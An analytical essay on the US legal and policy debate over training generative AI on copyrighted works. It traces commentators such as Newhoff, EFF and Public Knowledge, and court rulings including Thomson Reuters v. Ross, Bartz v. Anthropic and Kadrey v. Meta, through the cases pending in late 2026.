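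In the same post, Newhoff explained why he called AI song generators toys rather than tools for artists. Adobe has about 25 million creative users, he wrote, and nobody is restarting nuclear plants to run its software, so AI companies spending billions must be after a much larger public. That's a fair inference about Suno and Udio, which he expected to sell subscriptions to people who would otherwise listen to musicians. He predicted that the plan would lose money, but that if it succeeded, the toys would become substitutes for musicians. The inference is weaker for chatbots, whose makers can earn money from office work and programming. EFF would also object to the word "toys", because it thinks AI will help the amateurs Newhoff had in mind express themselves.

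### The quarrel over the NO FAKES Act

Newhoff answered EFF directly in 2024, but about likeness, not AI training. The NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress, would give everyone a property right in their likeness, including their voice, so they could act against unauthorised AI replicas. EFF's Corynne McSherry opposed it that April. As Newhoff quoted her on The Illusion of More, she warned that existing state laws on likeness had become "a money-making machine" for suppressing speech and that the bill would add a national layer. She also objected that the right could last 70 years after a person's death.

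Newhoff replied that 70 years was the maximum, and that heirs would have to renew the right and show that the likeness was still in authorised public use. He followed her links to lawsuits over songs and games and found weak claims, which in his view showed that courts were keeping the law within its limits. The correction was useful, though even a weak lawsuit can be expensive to defend.

McSherry also argued that people with little bargaining power might sign away broad rights to their likeness, and that a music publisher could end up suing a performer for using her own image. Newhoff answered that avoiding this was a matter of the owner's "savvy and legal representation", and no reason to oppose the right itself. He is correct that a right can be worth having even if some people sell it badly. But performers without bargaining power tend to lack good lawyers, so his answer mostly restated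 her point.

Newhoff spent more of the post on EFF's motives. He accused it of pretending to want a better bill and to care about creators, and predicted that it would never endorse any law on AI likenesses. As evidence, he listed other laws and disputes on which he thought EFF had been wrong. The list explains why he distrusts EFF's calls for improvement, but it doesn't show that McSherry was insincere.

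Public Knowledge's position is evidence against treating all such objections as a pretence. Garcia and Rose broadly supported a federal right against digital replicas while defending AI training as fair use. They said much would depend on the details, including whether a person could sign the right over to someone else. Limiting such transfers would address McSherry's example of the performer while keeping the right.

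### Who gets the licence money

The evidence partly supports EFF. Public Knowledge counted more than 100 licensing deals between AI companies and publishers by February 2025, covering over 700 news brands. OpenAI's agreement with News Corp alone is worth $250 million over five years. Public Knowledge concluded that deals on this scale undermine the claim that licensing is worthless to creators or too complicated. This conclusion separates it further from EFF. It still regarded training as fair use, and it listed journalists among those who had yet to benefit.

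Glyn Moody, who also writes for Masnick's Techdirt, expected creators to get almost nothing from licensing. In *Copyright Licensing For AI Training Won't Make Anything "Fair"* (2025), he argued that a fee spread over so many works would be tiny for each one, and that the total would go to collecting societies or large companies. He compared such licensing with the European Union's right for press publishers, under which, he said, few countries had bothered to give journalists their share. His arithmetic suits the open web, where a fee might cover billions of pages, but not News Corp, which can negotiate for its whole archive at once.

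The clearest figures on how authors and publishers share AI money come from Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of claims that it had pirated books, which a judge approved in July 2026. NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* put the payment at around $3,100 a book, which authors split with their publishers, and reported that the lawyers received more than $100 million. Charles Graeber, one of the three lead plaintiffs, said he was "much poorer" for the case because of the work he had turned down. The money is compensation for piracy, not a licence fee, so it is only a rough guide. But authors did get a share, which the lunch-money comparison doesn't account for.

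Whether licensing would benefit creators depends largely on who owns the copyright. The Copyright Alliance's *Generative AI Licensing Isn't Just Possible, It's Essential* argues that voluntary licensing can bring copyright owners meaningful compensation, but the owner is often the creator's employer or record label. Staff reporters usually have no rights to license, and EFF is probably right that they would receive little of the money. A novelist or illustrator who has kept the copyright could license it directly or refuse, and EFF's argument gives that person no reason to prefer going unpaid.

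## 2025 and 2026: the Copyright Office and the courts take up market harm

Ross Intelligence, the start-up that Westlaw refused to license, lost the first US ruling on whether AI training is fair use. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court decision. Ross obtained material based on them through a contractor, LegalEase, and used it to train its search tool. On 11 February 2025 Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting in a Delaware trial court, reversed his earlier decision and held that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes, the ABA Journal reported.

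Bibas rejected Ross's fair-use defence mainly on the first factor, purpose, and the fourth, market harm. Ross's purpose was commercial and much the same as Westlaw's, to help lawyers find relevant law. According to Dunning and Bepko (2026), in *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, he found harm both to Westlaw and to a potential market for data to train legal AI. The other two factors favoured Ross but did not outweigh the first and fourth. Bibas also stressed that Ross's tool was not generative AI, since it answered questions with existing judicial opinions. The harm therefore came from a rival product rather than from copies of headnotes in its output, which helps copyright owners in cases where a model's output copies nothing.

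Newhoff was encouraged, and predicted on The Illusion of More that in cases over whole novels, songs and pictures, the second and third fair-use factors "will surely go to plaintiffs", leaving developers to rely on the other two. He admitted that developers could also cite the remark about generative AI in their favour.

### The Copyright Office accepts market dilution

In May 2025 the Copyright Office released a draft report on AI training, based on the inquiry that Newhoff, Copia and Public Knowledge had answered. It concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. On the fourth fair-use factor, market harm, the report considered more than whether a new product replaces a particular work. It also accepted the theory of market dilution, in which a flood of AI outputs of the same kind hurts a work's market even if none of them copies it. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke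 (2025) noted that the office acknowledged it was in "uncharted territory" but relied on the speed and scale at which AI produces content to support the theory.

The report's discussion of dilution quotes Newhoff's comment that a potential threat to authorship "cannot, by definition, 'promote the progress' of 'authorship'", but the office did not adopt his authorship test. Dilution is one kind of market harm, which a court weighs along with everything else, while Newhoff would count the replacement of human authors against a use regardless of its effect on sales.

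The report does not bind any court. The White House fired Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, the day after the report's release. Newhoff (2025) described the firings at the office and at the Library of Congress as part of a "War on Smart".

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate sites. It had also bought printed books, torn off the bindings and scanned the pages, as Judge William Alsup recounted in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use*. Three authors sued. On 23 June 2025 Alsup ruled separately on three uses of the books, in a summary quoted by Sookman (2025), in *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use*:

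- Training Claude on the books was "exceedingly transformative" and fair.
- Scanning the purchased books was fair, because each scan merely replaced a print copy that Anthropic already owned.
- Anthropic had no right to keep pirated copies in its central library.

Petersen (2025) explained that the ruling on market harm rested on findings that Claude neither reproduced the authors' books nor displaced demand for them. PYMNTS reported that Alsup dismissed the worry about competition from new works by comparing it to a complaint about "training schoolchildren to write well". That comparison doesn't account for scale, since a class of schoolchildren could not put thousands of novels on sale in a week.

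Alsup treated the pirated copies separately because each use of a work needs its own fair-use analysis. Anthropic had wanted a permanent, general library, which was a different purpose from training a model, so the fairness of the training could not excuse the pirated copies. Alsup also doubted that a later fair use could justify anyone's downloading from a pirate site, but said he did not have to decide the case on that rule.

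### Why Meta won in Kadrey

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta against 13 authors. He agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative, so the first factor favoured Meta. But he accused Alsup of "blowing off" market harm, which he called "the most important factor in the fair use analysis". Bruni notes that Chhabria also thought Meta's use of pirated copies was not decisive.

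On market harm, the authors mainly argued that Meta's model would reproduce their books and that Meta should have paid for training licences. Chhabria rejected both arguments. He found market dilution "far more promising", according to Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models* (2025). White & Case's *Two California District Judges Rule That Using Books to Train AI* quotes him as writing that no other use had "anything near the potential to flood the market with competing works".

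Meta won anyway because the authors had hardly any evidence of dilution. Chauvet and Lam (2025), in *Second District Court Finds Fair Use in Evaluating Use of Copyrighted Works*, explain that the authors had to win the fourth factor decisively to outweigh such a transformative purpose. Chhabria would not assume that their sales had suffered. He called the consequences of his ruling "limited" because it decided only these 13 authors' claims. His support for the dilution theory did not affect the result, and other judges are free to ignore it.

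### The reactions

The Authors Guild, which represents writers, said Chhabria had agreed with its long-standing argument about flooding the market. EFF agreed with Alsup and rejected Chhabria's dilution theory. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) objected that the Supreme Court had limited the fourth factor to substitution in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994). That case was about a song parody, and the Court was explaining that a parody may destroy demand by ridiculing the original without causing the kind of harm that counts. The Court did not have to consider a machine that could produce thousands of rival songs.

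Newhoff responded to *Bartz* on 26 June in the post *Not So Fast: Some Oddities in the Anthropic Fair Use Opinion*. On 7 July, he discussed both rulings in *The Courts Should Embrace the Novelty of Generative AI in Copyright Law*, published on The Illusion of More. He called the two judges' findings of transformative use "tautological" because he thought they lacked proper analysis. He wanted courts to read the fourth factor broadly enough to cover the whole market for works of the same kind, but conceded that the AI industry's narrower reading "has some merit" under traditional analysis.

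His best argument was that Chhabria's findings on the first and fourth factors are inconsistent. If AI books compete with the authors' books, both exist to entertain and inform readers, and it is hard to see how their purposes differ. Chhabria could reply that Meta's model also edits emails and translates text, so its overall purpose differs even if some of its output competes with books, though that reply would not help the maker of a song generator much.

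Newhoff was less persuasive about online videos that combine human scripts with AI pictures. He argued that their makers work for a share of advertising revenue, not for the rewards of copyright, so the videos do not serve copyright's purpose. But newspapers and television also rely partly on advertising, and they are still part of the copyright system.

EFF later developed its case against dilution in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026). The brief argues that novelists have never had the right to control the market for books that copy nothing from their own. Its example is Naomi Novik, who learned to write through fan fiction and then published fantasy novels that compete with the books she learned from. Unlike an AI company, however, Novik is one writer and did not first copy millions of books into a database.

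The brief also argues that a developer should not be held responsible for the books that other people make with its tool. This would be a good defence if the developer had only supplied the tool, but it also made the training copies itself, and the fourth factor covers the effect of that copying on the market.

### Are lost licence fees a market harm?

Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count the fees the authors might have earned from training licences. Like Lemley and Casey, they thought the argument was circular, since a developer owes a fee only if its use is unfair. If missed fees always counted, owners would win the fourth factor in every case. Bibas had taken the opposite view in the Ross case, writing that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough".

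Keith Kupferschmid, head of the Copyright Alliance, replied that the objection applies only to hypothetical markets, and that companies were already buying training licences. The Copyright Office's draft report likewise said that unlicensed training would be harder to excuse where licences were available. Newhoff agreed with Kupferschmid and also questioned the precedent Chhabria had cited, *Tresona v. Burbank High School*, which concerned a school's use of small amounts of music. He thought that case had almost nothing in common with generative AI.

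An existing market weakens the circularity objection but doesn't fully answer it. A company may pay to avoid a lawsuit it expects to win, and some licences include more than permission to copy. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) points out that publishers can sell access to paywalled or real-time material whether or not training is fair use.

The federal appeals court in New York took a middle position in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994). It counted lost fees against an oil company whose scientists had photocopied journal articles, because a workable system for licensing photocopies existed. That precedent binds the judge in The New York Times's case against OpenAI, but not the judges in California.

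### One novel among millions

Suppose a thriller sells 10,000 copies a year. A developer copies it along with millions of other books to train a model, and people use the model to write thousands of new thrillers that copy nothing from the original. Sales of the original then fall to 9,000 a year.

As EFF understands market substitution, none of the 1,000 lost sales counts, because no reader has found the original author's expression in another book. EFF gives the example of Julia Quinn, who wrote the Bridgerton romances. If her fans buy AI romances instead, she has no claim unless those books are substantially similar to hers.

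Under market dilution, the 1,000 lost sales can count as market harm, but only if the training helped cause the loss. Sales might have fallen because the book was getting old or because human rivals had published more. The model would also probably have written the new thrillers just as well without this book. A judge who considers the book alone would therefore find almost no harm. Dilution helps the author only if the judge considers the effect of training on copyrighted novels generally. *Campbell* gives some support for that approach, because the Supreme Court asked in that case what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread.

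Newhoff's authorship test depends on whether an AI tool helps or harms authorship, not on sales. The training fails the test if most of the thrillers come from people who type a sentence and publish the result, even if the original still sells 10,000 copies, but it might pass if novelists mainly use the model to work out plots for their own books. A general-purpose model will have both kinds of user, and Newhoff thought that courts "likely cannot obtain sufficient facts" to decide which effect such a tool has. He took this as a reason to be sceptical of fair use, but a judge could as easily take it as a reason not to adopt the test.

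EFF disputes his assumption that AI output mostly lacks a human author. Its brief says that the Copyright Office has registered more than 6,000 works made with AI. These registrations show that some users are authors, but not what share of AI output they account for.

### Edward Lee's constitutional objection

Edward Lee (2025), a law professor, told a Senate committee that he agreed with the outcomes in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, but said training might not be fair if a model routinely reproduced protected works. In *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, he argues that the market dilution theory is unconstitutional.

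The case for that view begins with the Constitution, which lets Congress protect authors' writings to promote progress, and with the rule that copyright does not protect ideas, such as the idea of a thriller. If a court counts new thrillers against an AI developer even though they copy nothing, it seems to give existing novelists some control over the genre.

The objection goes too far. A court that accepted dilution would hold the developer liable for copying the books it trained on, which copyright covers, but would not stop anyone from writing or selling a thriller. Lee's point would be stronger if the court ordered the developer to destroy the model or based damages on sales lost to lawful books.

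### The cases in December 2026

Copyright owners filed eight new AI lawsuits in November 2026, according to *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026). Earlier lawsuits are further along.

On 29 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld Thomson Reuters's victory over Ross, in the first appellate ruling on AI training and fair use. The judges considered it an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticised the court's treatment of merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be put in only a few ways. Madigan (2026) stated his conclusion in the title of *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. But the developer of a general-purpose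 model can still point out that Ross built a direct competitor to Westlaw, and the decision does not bind courts in New York or California.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz* ended the authors' piracy claims and meant that no appeals court would review Alsup's ruling on training. Anthropic was paying for pirated copies and had won on training, although Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Settlement Has Historic Implications* described signs that the law was shifting towards copyright owners. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reported that the authors in *Kadrey* have asked Chhabria for permission to appeal.

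In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers asked Judge Eumi Lee in March 2026 to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs in training and in Claude's output, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic replied that the training was fair use and that users were responsible for any lyrics Claude produced, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

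Law360 reported in *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* that the judge seemed open at one hearing to treating "mash-up" lyrics as fair use. At a later hearing, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reported that a judge also dismissed publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs but allowed them to try again.

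*In re Mosaic* is a suit by authors against the AI companies Databricks and MosaicML over Books3, a collection of pirated books that MosaicML admits downloading. On 18 December, Judge Charles Breyer will hear both sides' requests for a ruling without trial, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026). In their August brief in this case, EFF and the Chamber of Progress also argued against making fair use depend on where a developer got its copies, saying this would endanger public datasets such as Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. At least 64% of the language models published from 2019 to 2023 used Common Crawl, according to a study cited in the brief. But Common Crawl collects pages that anyone can read online, so a judge could distinguish it from a collection of pirated books.

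**The New York Times and OpenAI.** Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan is handling the Times's suit with about a dozen others, in which publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Both sides have asked him to decide fair use without a trial. He accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). EFF and Public Knowledge supported OpenAI, and Newhoff's new employer, the Association of American Publishers, supported the plaintiffs. Samuelson, Sprigman and Sag, the professors Newhoff had attacked in 2023, supported neither party.

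The Justice Department filing that Masnick praised backs OpenAI on training. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (2026), the department calls the dilution theory "deeply flawed", arguing that a model's outputs are a separate use from its training and that works which merely share a genre do not cause the kind of market harm that counts. The first argument is questionable, because companies train generative models in order to produce outputs. The department also repeats the argument that licence fees would favour the largest technology firms, but takes no position on whether licensing would be feasible.

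### Newhoff's predictions

Newhoff was right in 2024 that suits without evidence of copied output would be difficult. The authors in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* had no such evidence, and both groups lost on training. Newhoff thought the Times had a stronger case because ChatGPT had repeated its articles. OpenAI has since said that its expert found only 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), though a count of verbatim outputs could miss close paraphrases.

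Newhoff was wrong that the third factor, the amount taken, would surely favour copyright owners. Judge Chhabria found that this factor favoured Meta, even though the company had copied whole books, because models work better when trained on more high-quality text, according to the US Copyright Office's summary of *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

Newhoff also expected the Times and OpenAI to reach a licensing deal, but they were still in court in November 2026. His forecast of poor profits for AI music services is harder to check without published accounts from Suno and Udio. The Illusion of More closed before the 2026 rulings, and no post by Newhoff about them is known.
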